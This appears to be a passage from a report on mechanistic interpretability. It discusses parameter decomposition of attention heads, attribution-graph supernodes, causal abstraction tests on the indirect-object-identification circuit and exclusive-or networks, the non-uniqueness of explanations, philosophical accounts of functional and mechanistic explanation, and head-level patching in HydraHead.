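Each term of the sum is a *subcomponent*. It measures how far its input points along V_c and outputs U_c scaled by that amount. Δ is what remains of the original matrix after subtracting the subcomponents. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and they need not be perpendicular.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down while requiring the model's predictions to hold when everything unimportant is removed. A subcomponent with importance 0 can be set anywhere from fully off to fully on, and an optimiser searches for the settings that most disrupt the predictions. This is stricter than switching off all the unimportant subcomponents together. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged,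 but removing only one changes it, so the stricter test counts both as important.

The model has 67 million parameters. After training, about 10,000 subcomponents were in use, about 205 of them at a typical token. The split is not yet very accurate. When the importance estimates are used as masks, the model predicts text only about as well as the original did after 9 per cent of its training.

In the attention layer that contains head 1.1, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 matter at nearly every token. Together they raise attention to recent tokens in several heads, most strongly in 1.1. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention. This is better evidence of a shared function than the attention patterns alone, because one intervention affects all these heads.

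The heads still seem to differ in what they carry. Braun and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads' output-value matrices read from and write to, and found little more overlap than random matrices would have. The effects are weak, but they suggest that several heads attend to the previous token to fetch different information from it, and so share only the condition of the role.

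Smaller parts don't match functions one to one either. Query subcomponent 316 also combines with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this pair directs attention to the boundaries between phrases, so the query subcomponent serves two functions. Conversely, two pairs overlap in detecting phrases such as "it is" and "there is". Both pairs use the same query subcomponent, which responds to most forms of "to be" but usually affects the output only when a word such as "it" or "there" came earlier. After "she", it responds with little effect, so the detector in this case is the pair rather than either subcomponent alone.

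### A circuit of 150 parts

Braun and colleagues used the subcomponents to trace how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the subcomponents this prediction needs, once with the damaging settings and once without.

| Circuit | Rest switched off according to the importance estimates | Rest set to do the most damage |
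|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The figures are the probability of "her". The small circuit is easy to interpret. Four subcomponents take information from "princess" that the subject is female and carry it to "lost", and two respond to "lost" and raise the logits of pronouns that could follow it. In this report's terms, the first path contains a mover and the second starts from a detector.

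The small circuit would easily pass a standard test of sufficiency, since it predicts "her" with more confidence than the whole model. But the stricter test shows that it omits a lot, as its six subcomponents don't suppress other paths through the model that lead to other words. The larger circuit does much better on this test, although it also loses some accuracy. Its two strongest paths contain almost the same six subcomponents, and Braun and colleagues don't try to explain what most of its other subcomponents do.

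For "The prince lost his crown", the larger circuit has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the first sentence's circuit of 150. The shared subcomponents include the path from "lost" but not the one carrying femaleness. The small circuit for "his" has its own path from "prince", whose parts respond in both male and female contexts. When only those six subcomponents were run on the sentence about the princess, the model predicted "his". The masculine pronoun may therefore be a default that the female path overrides, which would be hard to see from a list of subcomponents without comparing what they do.

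### Putting the parts back into groups

Researchers who start from small parts soon have too many to examine. This is a familiar problem with *attribution graphs*, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) use to trace single predictions. The parts are *features*, which a separate network learns as it imitates the model's MLP blocks. Each feature is active on relatively few inputs. The graph records how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output, with the attention patterns held fixed.

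*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B produces a graph of 600 to 5,000 features, which takes an experienced person about two hours to interpret. The usual solution is to group features that seem to do the same job into a *supernode*. One published graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has 21 features in five named groups.

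Birardi and Paulo automated the grouping. A language model picks out the concepts in the prompt and writes four or five more prompts about them. Fixed rules then give each feature a role based on where it is active.

| Role | Typical behaviour on the test prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | responds most strongly to the same word each time | "iPhone" |
| Concept | responds to several related words | "Edward", "Hopper" and the title of one of his paintings |
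| Relationship | responds weakly or strongly to much of the sentence | "(capital) related" |
| Say X | responds to words such as "is" just before a particular word, in layer 7 or later | "Say (capital)" |

The extra prompts can change a feature's label. One feature in layer 20 responds to "is" in the original sentence and might be mistaken for a detector of that word. In the extra prompts it responds to "is", "the" and "as", but mainly when "capital" comes next, so its label under the rules is "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form one supernode. In the Dallas graph, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes.

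To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer a different question from the one in the prompt. For example, they suppressed the features for one state, city and capital and amplified those for another. A swap counted as successful if the new answer appeared in the model's continuation. They tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and adjusted the strength of the intervention when a swap failed. As a control, they swapped the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers, drawing three random sets per pair and adjusting the strength in the same way.

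| Answer to be changed | Best combination for each pair | Best single combination for all pairs | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a company | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

The first column overstates the method's success because it counts the best of seven attempts. The figures in the second column use one combination throughout, without the later adjustment of strength, and are still well above the random control for capitals, authors and founders. More features did not always help. Swapping the groups for the book and its author worked for 66.7 per cent of pairs, but adding the group for the character named in the prompt reduced this to 5.6 per cent.

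Birardi and Paulo also compared their groups with the human ones by trying to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about 49 other states. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38. Amplifying the most influential features without regard to groups succeeded for at most 6. The automatic groups used about 97 features at a time, while the human groups used 4. When they shuffled the labels on the human-selected features, every attempt failed. But the features selected under the shuffled labels also had less than a third as much influence on the output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

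These tests are stronger evidence for the names of the groups than for the four roles. A swap selects features by concept, so it can include both a feature for "Texas" and one labelled "Say (Texas)". The swap would work equally well if the rules had confused the two roles. The rules also use the word that follows to infer what a "Say X" feature writes, rather than measuring it.

Birardi and Paulo checked whether the four roles correspond to natural clusters by using standard methods to cluster about 8,000 features, described by six measures of their activity. The best number of clusters was 8 by one method, 10 by another and 13 by a third. The rules that assign features to roles agreed moderately with a division into four clusters (0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat better with a division into ten (0.62). The rules also put some features from early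 layers in the dictionary role by default, and these features seem to form two different populations. Birardi and Paulo therefore describe the four roles as a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure.

Changing any of the main thresholds by 10 per cent altered at most 1.5 per cent of the labels, so few features lie close to a boundary. The labels are therefore repeatable, but this doesn't show that four is the right number of categories. The clustering uses much the same measures as the rules, so it doesn't test whether other measures would divide the features differently.

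### Replacements or better fillers?

This work may suggest that smaller parts make roles unnecessary, and the circuit for "her" offers some support for this. The six subcomponents that have a clear explanation fail the strict test. The 150 that come closer to the model's computation include many that nobody has described. If these undescribed parts don't fall into groups with recognisable functions, a complete explanation might have to list them individually.

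The other reading keeps roles but assigns them to different parts. The definition of a role doesn't require the part that fills it to be a whole head, but it does set a minimum size. A mover needs at least a way of selecting a token and a way of writing what it finds there, so a query-key direction, which copies nothing, can't be a mover by itself. The part may also be larger than a head, as with the subcomponents that direct attention to the previous token in several heads at once.

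The evidence so far fits the second reading better. Ahmad and colleagues describe each direction by what it favours, and Braun and colleagues explain the two main paths to "her" by what each carries or detects. In attribution graphs, researchers regroup features by function to follow the computation. In the swaps to Austin, a group of 4 features and a group of 97 can have nearly the same effect, which repeats at a smaller scale what backups and rival circuits suggested about heads.

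But the regrouping is weak evidence that roles are natural units of the network. People chose the four roles from earlier case studies and adjusted the thresholds by hand on trial circuits, and the clustering supports at least twice as many groups. The scheme also has no mover or inhibitor, because it groups only features that imitate MLP blocks, in graphs that freeze attention. Its success with capitals and authors therefore doesn't test whether movers and inhibitors are the right units for attention.

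## Is there only one correct description of a network in terms of roles?

Two researchers could agree on the parts of a network, whether heads or smaller pieces, and still describe its steps differently, because there is often more than one way to compute the same answer. If two chains of roles pass every test on the same network, we need some further reason to call one of them the explanation. Whether two chains can both pass depends on what it means for a network to carry out a chain of roles, which the theory of causal abstraction defines exactly.

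### When an algorithm describes a network

Researchers can read every weight and intermediate value in a network, so in one sense they already know how it computes its output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) start from this point in *Causal Abstraction* and ask when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of those numbers.

An algorithm here is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from the others. An *alignment* gives every variable its own group of values inside the network, with no overlap between groups, and a rule for translating those values into a value of the variable. Anything left over goes into an unused group. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

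translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

One can change the network and translate the result, or translate first and change the algorithm, and end in the same state either way.

Geiger and colleagues break an alignment down into three operations, and a role-based explanation of IOI uses all three. It leaves out some parts, such as the heads outside the circuit. It merges other parts, so that four heads become one inhibitor. It also merges values, so that many vectors count as "the repeated name came first".

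The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching. The researcher takes the activations aligned with a variable in the algorithm from the network's run on one input, the source, and puts them into its run on another, the base. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm to predict what the network should output.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. A graded measure is needed in practice, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large models as aiming for approximate abstraction.

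The IOI chain can be written as such an algorithm. Number the two names in the opening clause 1 and 2:

- detector: D = the number of the name that occurs again later
- inhibitor: I = D, now available at the last token
- mover: M = the name whose number is not I
- output: M

For example, the base could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name, "John", is name 2, so D and I are both 2 and the algorithm outputs "Mary". The source could be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", where I is 1. Putting the source's value of I into the base changes I to 1 and leaves D at 2. The mover must now avoid name 1, so the algorithm outputs "John". The matching intervention in GPT-2 small replaces the output of heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 at the last token with their output from the source. If the algorithm is right, the model should now prefer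 "John".

A rival algorithm could store the repeated name in I instead of its position. The same swap would then steer the mover away from "Alice", who is not in the sentence, so the mover would not favour "John". Wang and colleagues' fitted sum for GPT-2 small supports the position version. With the position signal reversed and the token signal random, it gives a logit difference of −2.31, which corresponds to "John". The position-only algorithm is still an approximation, because the sum also has a smaller term for the name's identity and describes an average over sentences.

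### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

The rival versions of the inhibitor make different predictions, so an experiment can distinguish between them. Exclusive-or is a smaller example that shows when this is possible. It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A".

| A, B | Either | Both | Only A | Only B | Output |
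|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first method uses the columns "either" (at least one input is 1) and "both", and the second uses "only A" and "only B". The two methods produce identical outputs using different roles. In the first, "both" blocks an answer that "either" would otherwise produce, somewhat like an inhibitor. In the second, "only A" and "only B" are detectors that each support the answer, and nothing blocks it.

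Suppose a network has two hidden units between its inputs and its output, and we run it on (0, 1) but give the second unit the value it has on (1, 0). If the units compute "either" and "both", the output stays the same, because each unit has the same value on these two inputs. If they compute "only A" and "only B", the second unit drops from 1 to 0 and the output changes to 0. This one swap is enough to tell which method the network uses. No reinterpretation of the "either" and "both" units can make them fit the second method, because they don't record which input was on, so "only A" can't be recovered from them.

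In other networks, no swap of the variables can separate the two methods. Consider a network with two hidden layers. The first has three units, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The second has two:

- an "either" unit, which is 1 if any first-layer unit is 1;
- a blocking unit, which is 1 if "both" is 1 and the other two are 0.

The output is 1 if "either" is 1 and the blocking unit is 0. The blocking unit has the same value as "both" on every normal input, so swaps in the second layer agree perfectly with the first method. Swaps in the first layer also agree perfectly with the second method. If "only A" or "only B" is 1, the "either" unit is on, the blocking unit is off and the output is 1. If "only A" and "only B" are 0, the two second-layer units are equal and the output is 0. The network therefore returns "only A or only B" under every swap of those two variables, whatever the value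 of "both".

Someone who tested either method on this network would find an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent and might stop testing. The two methods conflict less than they appear to, since a longer description could include both layers and both sets of variables. But one cannot tell from a perfect score that a longer description exists.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

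To find out how common such ambiguity is, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive-or perfectly. They searched for explanations with the two methods researchers use on larger models.

One search began with circuits. It tested every possible subnetwork on its own, kept those that made no errors, and looked for ways to label each neuron in them as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neuron's values. It found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations. The other search began with algorithms. It took two formulas for exclusive-or and looked for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps under every interchange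 intervention. It found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each formula.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

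Not all of these explanations are serious rivals. An appendix lists the results for another exclusive-or network of the same size in enough detail to check this. The circuit search found 59 circuits and 114,230 labellings. The algorithm search tried 56 formulas, and only four aligned with the network, in a total of 12 ways. All four are built from "either" and "both" or their negations. Two differ from each other only in which steps they negate, and the other two add a redundant step. The formula "only A or only B", which the list of 56 should include, is not among the four. So interchange interventions can distinguish between the two methods in the table above, at least in this network. Much of the remaining ambiguity is about location, because two neurons in the first layer can each serve as "either".

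The number of labellings is huge for a different reason. The circuit search compares labels only on normal runs, so it counts labels that a causal test could tell apart. In one circuit, for example, a second-layer neuron reads from a neuron labelled "not both" and another labelled "neither". It can be labelled either "OR of the two" or "copy of 'not both'", because these differ only when "neither" is 1 and "not both" is 0, which no input produces. An interchange intervention can produce that combination by putting the "neither" neuron's value on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1). The OR label then predicts a 1 and the copy label predicts a 0. The circuit search's totals therefore overstate how much choice remains after causal tests. The algorithm search is the fairer measure, and it still usually fails to give a unique answer. In the basic setup, an average of 2.7 formulas aligned with each network.

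Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why it would. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. But networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Networks that do more may allow fewer explanations, which gives some hope for language models, but computing four logic gates is much simpler than predicting ordinary text.

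### When the map does the computing

The alignments in these small networks assign whole neurons to variables. In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform a layer's values into new coordinates, make the swap there and transform back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this transformation, which they call the alignment map, can be any function that loses no information. They prove that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task, given four further assumptions:

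- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- every layer has a different state for every input;
- for every possible answer, each layer has some state that leads to it;
- the network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

In the proof, the map does the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to turn a state into the answer. Since each input leaves a different state, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the state and calculate what the algorithm's variables should be. After a swap, the new coordinates may not correspond to any state that the network normally reaches. The map can then be defined to match them to a state from which the network happens to give the algorithm's answer. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-unit network for "either" and "both", because its hidden layer has the same state for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Sutter and colleagues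 prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely have no such collisions.

They also trained such maps on IOI, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the order of the names is "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". This variable corresponds roughly to the detector in the IOI chain, so the experiment tests only part of the chain. The map was a small invertible neural network applied to the middle layer. It reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights. Those models cannot do IOI, so the theorem, which applies only to networks that perform the task, does not cover this result.

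Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the coordinates, became more accurate roughly as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, and came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training. More complicated maps succeeded earlier in training, and an eight-layer map worked at every stage.

Sutter and colleagues also trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and the accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned to handle particular names, whereas the claimed variable concerns only their order. A description of the model's own computation should not depend on which names the researcher used to find it.

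These results do not undermine the 2022 evidence for the IOI inhibitors. Wang and colleagues moved the outputs of whole heads between sentences without training a map, so their result could not have come from one. But roles are less tied to particular components than heads are, and finding a role that is spread over a layer requires some kind of map. A successful swap is weaker evidence about the network when the map has more freedom.

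### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. Most work on causal abstraction already uses linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store information in linear subspaces, and linear maps gave the sensible result for IOI. But this restriction needs a justification, because other research has found that networks store some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues find the linear hypothesis intuitively appealing here but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may partly learn the task. Requiring a map to work on new names seems a better restriction, since it assumes no particular form of storage, and it would have excluded the maps for the untrained models.

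Another restriction is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that researchers should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

A second reply is to require several kinds of evidence. An interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent gives no information about the parts of the network that the alignment ignores. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. In the network with two hidden layers, a researcher who had confirmed one method would then have to explain the other layer too. They also cite a 2024 framework by Vilas and colleagues, based on neuroscience, for testing an explanation at several levels. The tests of the IOI movers'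 attention, output and dependence described earlier already follow this approach. Each additional test can eliminate candidates, but none guarantees that only one will remain.

Another option is to stop requiring a single correct description. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Méloux and colleagues note that a dispute about patches that work through dormant pathways was partly about whether an explanation has to be unique. Makelov, Lange and Nanda objected that such patches misrepresent how the model works, while Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. This reply is convincing when two descriptions agree under every possible intervention, as the two formulations of mechanics do, but less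 so when they agree only on the interventions someone has tried. For example, the labels "OR of the two" and "copy of 'not both'" work equally well on normal inputs, but one of them gives a wrong prediction after a swap.

### Comparing families of networks

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an algorithm, rather than which one algorithm describes a network. Their approach doesn't require identifying the shared algorithm. They call a network an *implementation* of an algorithm if the algorithm is a good enough abstraction of the network. Two algorithms are *interpretively equivalent* if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. When the match is only approximate, they measure the distance from each implementation of one algorithm to the nearest implementation of the other,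 and take the largest of these distances.

By this definition, the two methods for exclusive-or are different even though one network can implement both. The network with two hidden layers belongs to both families, but the network whose only hidden units are "either" and "both" belongs to only one. Méloux and colleagues found this kind of overlap when several algorithms fitted one network. Comparing whole families keeps the overlap from making the algorithms seem the same.

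No one can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. They take a model and alter parts outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether the model's internal representations are closer to those of its altered version or to those of the other model. The measure of closeness is how well a linear transformation can convert one set of representations into the other. If both models use the same algorithm, neither comparison should win consistently. They repeat this n times in each direction, and s is the number of times the altered version is at least as close:

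congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

With n = 10 there are 20 comparisons. If the altered version wins all 20, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. If it wins 10, the congruity is 1, and if it wins 14, the congruity is 0.6.

They first tried the test on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once, four based on sorting and two on counting. They then built a transformer for each algorithm and produced 100 variants of each transformer. Pairs of models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The measure therefore distinguishes the algorithms and reflects how different they are.

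For IOI, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and about 2.9 billion parameters. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. This fits the differences that Tigges and colleagues found between the chains in Pythia and GPT-2 small. However, Pythia-160M was unexpectedly close to GPT-2 Medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva do not know why, but they suggest that the movers in these models may have similar representations.

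The result for IOI is weaker evidence than the result for the number lists. The Pythia models could have similar representations simply because they share an architecture and training data. The procedure also depends on knowing which parts lie outside the circuit. If a model contains several circuits for the task, as some searches suggest, altering parts outside one of them could disturb another.

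The theory behind the test raises a more specific difficulty for roles. Sun and Toneva prove an upper bound on how different two algorithms can be:

difference between algorithms ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + difference between representations + error terms

Here κ, called interpretive compression, is the largest distance between two implementations of the same algorithm. Suppose the representations differ by 0.1 and the errors are negligible. If each κ is 0.1, the algorithms can differ by at most 0.3. If each κ is 5, the bound is 10.1, and similar representations guarantee very little. A chain of roles is meant to cover many different arrangements of heads, so its κ is likely to be large. This breadth makes roles useful for comparing models, but it also makes it harder to prove from two models' representations that they share the same roles.

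The definition still faces the problem of unrestricted maps. Which networks count as implementations depends on which alignments one allows, and Sun and Toneva note that allowing all of them makes κ as large as possible.

### Where and what

An explanation of a network must identify where the computation happens and what its steps are. Describing roles instead of components removes much of the ambiguity about where. For example, in one of the exclusive-or networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, two neurons can each fill the role "either", so the list of components can vary while the description in terms of roles stays the same. But the steps remain ambiguous, because more than one chain of roles can fit the same network.

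This affects the IOI inhibitor too. Its signal could mean "avoid name 2" or "choose name 1". These have the same effect in a sentence with only two names, so no swap between ordinary IOI sentences can tell them apart. Franco and colleagues' trace of head 8.6 is also consistent with both readings. A sentence with three names could separate them. The model would read "When Mary, John and Alice went to the store, John gave a drink to" but receive the inhibitors' output from a two-name sentence in which name 2 is repeated. The movers should then divide their attention between "Mary" and "Alice" if the signal means "avoid name 2", but attend to "Mary" if it means "choose name 1".

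## What does each kind of explanation let one explain, predict and change?

If further experiments fully explained how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, including what the inhibitors' signal means, a researcher could describe the result as a list of heads and connections or as a chain of roles. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about which kind of description explains what a system can do, though their examples were minds, brains and machines.

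### Capacities and the parts that have them

Robert Cummins argued for the second kind of explanation in his 1975 article "Functional Analysis". In his view, we explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how they combine in an organised way to produce the original one. For example, an assembly line can build a complicated product because each station does one easy task and the stations work in the right order. Cummins held that such an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original, differ from it in kind, and are organised in a complex way.

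The IOI chain does well on the first two counts. The capacity being explained is naming the person who receives something. Marking a repeated word, steering attention away from a position and copying an attended word are all simpler, and none requires any grasp of what giving is. By the same standard, the claim that head 9.9 identifies the human recipient explains very little, because it assigns the whole capacity to one part. The chain does less well on organisation, because it is only three steps in a row.

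Cummins' account does not require anyone to name the heads, which is also a weakness, because a sensible analysis of a capacity may be false of the system being explained. Adhikari's two-head model, for example, solves a reduced version of the same task without a separate detector or inhibitor. Anyone who offers the chain as an explanation of GPT-2 small therefore has to show that GPT-2 small has the simpler capacities and uses them.

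Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor gave a reason for leaving the parts out of an explanation, which is that very different parts can produce the same kind of state or thing. Philosophers call this *multiple realisation*. Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain cannot be identical to one type of brain state, since an octopus can presumably be in pain although its brain is very different from ours. Fodor extended the argument to sciences such as economics in "Special Sciences" (1974). Economists make generalisations about money, which can be coins, notes or cheques. A physicist who tried to restate such a generalisation in physical terms would end up with a long list of unrelated alternatives and would lose what they have in common.

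The statement "a mover copies the name that its query picks out" is true of head 9.9 in GPT-2 small and of head 15.14 in GPT-2 Medium. The same statement in terms of components is a list of heads: 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 in the small model, and 15.14 or 16.15 in the medium one. The list needs a new entry for every model and wouldn't help a researcher know what to look for in the next one. Putnam and Fodor would treat the role as the unit of explanation and the head numbers as details of one realisation.

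This argument is stronger the more the realisations differ. All these movers are attention heads, and they seem to copy in much the same way, through their output-value matrices. They are more like two machines of the same type in different places than like a human brain and an octopus brain. Adhikari's model differs more, but it performs the task without realising the chain.

Jaegwon Kim raised a harder objection in 1992, using the example of jade. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so testing fifty pieces of jadeite teaches a geologist nothing about nephrite. If the things that fill a role differ enough inside, a discovery about one of them gives no reason to expect the same of the others. The heads labelled backup name movers show this risk, because only half of them copy names much as the movers do. A finding about head 9.9 applies to another "mover" only as far as the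 two work alike, which their shared name does not establish.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that functional analysis cannot stand on its own. In their view, a functional analysis is a *mechanism sketch*, an account of a mechanism that leaves out some of its structure. Filling in the missing parts makes it a full mechanistic explanation.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies this tradition to neural networks. Functional decomposition divides a system by what its parts contribute, and structural decomposition divides it by the parts' physical or architectural properties. Localisation then matches each operation to a part. Scientists may infer that a part exists from its effects before they can observe it, but by localising an operation they commit to showing that something in the system performs it.

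By this standard the chain alone is a sketch, and adding the head numbers fills some of the gaps. On the account that Rabiza summarises, a mechanism consists of entities and the activities they engage in. The chain describes activities without identifying the entities, and a bare list of 26 heads would also fail because it leaves out the activities. A label such as "9.9" gives only a head's location. To complete the sketch, one would have to describe what in this head's weights enables it to copy names, and what makes the inhibitors attend to the second "John", which Wang and colleagues could not explain. One would also have to explain what the MLP blocks do. Piccinini and Craver's argument therefore counts against treating the chain as complete, but it does not favour the list.

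### One right level or several?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that the structures a trained network has learned contain an implicit explanation of its behaviour. They call the idealised form of this explanation the network's ur-explanation and argue that it is unique, so there is a single correct explanation to find. A proposed explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer match the network's activations. Circuit researchers usually measure faithfulness by comparing only outputs, which is a less demanding test.

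The chain "detect, inhibit, move" doesn't specify layers, so nobody can apply this test until they assign layers to its steps. In GPT-2 small, the detectors would go in layers 0 to 6, the inhibitors in layers 7 and 8, and the movers in layers 9 and 10. So Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with Piccinini and Craver that location is part of the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that only one explanation is correct is harder to accept, because in the exclusive-or network two different methods each passed every swap of their own variables. They could reply that the one correct explanation covers both hidden layers. For GPT-2 small, though, an explanation that complete might be far longer than any chain a person would write down.

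Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there is no "One True Decomposition". Biologists treat the firing of a neuron as a simple activity in one mechanism, then explain the firing by another mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real than the other, and which one matters depends on the research goal. Controlling a model's outputs, understanding how it generalises and detecting deception might each need a different decomposition. This position is known as *explanatory pluralism*.

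Williams and colleagues use it to reinterpret a familiar difficulty with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activations into interpretable features. Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder finds a few broad features or many narrow ones in the same activations. Researchers often regard this as a defect, which assumes that there is a correct number of features to recover.

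On this view, several descriptions of the IOI circuit can be true together. A mover is one step in the circuit, the head's query-key and output-value matrices carry out that step, and one can divide those matrices further into directions. But pluralism doesn't make every description acceptable. Williams and colleagues judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The claim that head 9.9 recognises the recipient fails by that standard, because the movers copy "John" instead of the recipient's name when researchers reverse the inhibitors' signals.

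Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis and testing it by looking for what stays the same when the implementation changes, for example between copies of a model trained from different random seeds. If the parts vary but their organisation doesn't, the organisation is probably the better unit. As examples, they cite circuits studied by Tigges and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues, in which the algorithm was more stable than the components. Hu and colleagues report something similar for sparse autoencoders, where individual features can differ between training runs while the subspace they occupy recurs.

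Comparing organisations, though, requires knowing what the parts do and how they depend on each other. Hu and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a component is causally relevant from claims about its causal role. To establish the role, a researcher should commit to one operation and derive which later quantities should change and which should not.

One example of organisation comes from research on mice. When experimenters briefly silenced a motor planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves, it did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Together, the results suggest that the two halves are partly redundant and can restore each other, which neither result would have established alone. Gong and colleagues used similar reasoning when they removed the movers and the backups, separately and then together.

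A description of roles is justified if it holds across implementations and still rules something out. Holding across implementations is not enough, because a vague description can do that just by being vague. For example, "some heads process names" is true of every model that can do indirect object identification (IOI).

### What components are good for

Researchers can remove a role only by intervening on the components that fill it. They can overwrite the output of head 9.9, edit its weights or leave it out of a smaller model, but to remove "the mover" from GPT-2 small, they must first find every head that fills the role, and self-repair makes some of them easy to miss.

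A list of heads also requires little interpretation. Two laboratories with the same code and data can check whether ablating head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by the same amount, but they might still disagree about what the head is for. A role label depends on the researchers' choice of inputs and thresholds and on how broadly they define the role, while a list depends on only some of these choices. For many engineering purposes, the label may add nothing. *HydraHead* cites earlier work in which Voita and colleagues found a few heads with specialised functions, such as following syntax or attending to rare words, and could prune most of the others with negligible loss.

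*HydraHead*, a design from researchers at Alibaba, shows what one can do with measurements on individual heads. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. *Linear attention* instead keeps a summary of fixed size, which takes much less computation on long texts but makes it worse at retrieving exact details. Most models that combine the two use only one type in each layer, but in *HydraHead*, heads in the same layer can have different types.

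The researchers started from Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448 heads in 28 layers, and looked for the heads it needs to retrieve an item hidden in a long text. They paired each prompt with a copy containing a different answer. Then they replaced one head's output with its output on the copy, held later attention outputs fixed so that those heads could not compensate, and calculated

importance = (m_original − m_patched) / (m_original − m_copy)

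Here m is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the replacement. If m is 8 on the original prompt, −8 on the copy and 6.4 after the patch, the importance is 1.6/16, or 0.1. The researchers also used path patching to find earlier heads that feed the important ones. About 6.5 per cent of heads (29) reached an importance of 0.01, and 407 were below 0.005. Ten layers contained a critical head alongside several replaceable ones, so choosing one attention type for a whole layer would have been wasteful.

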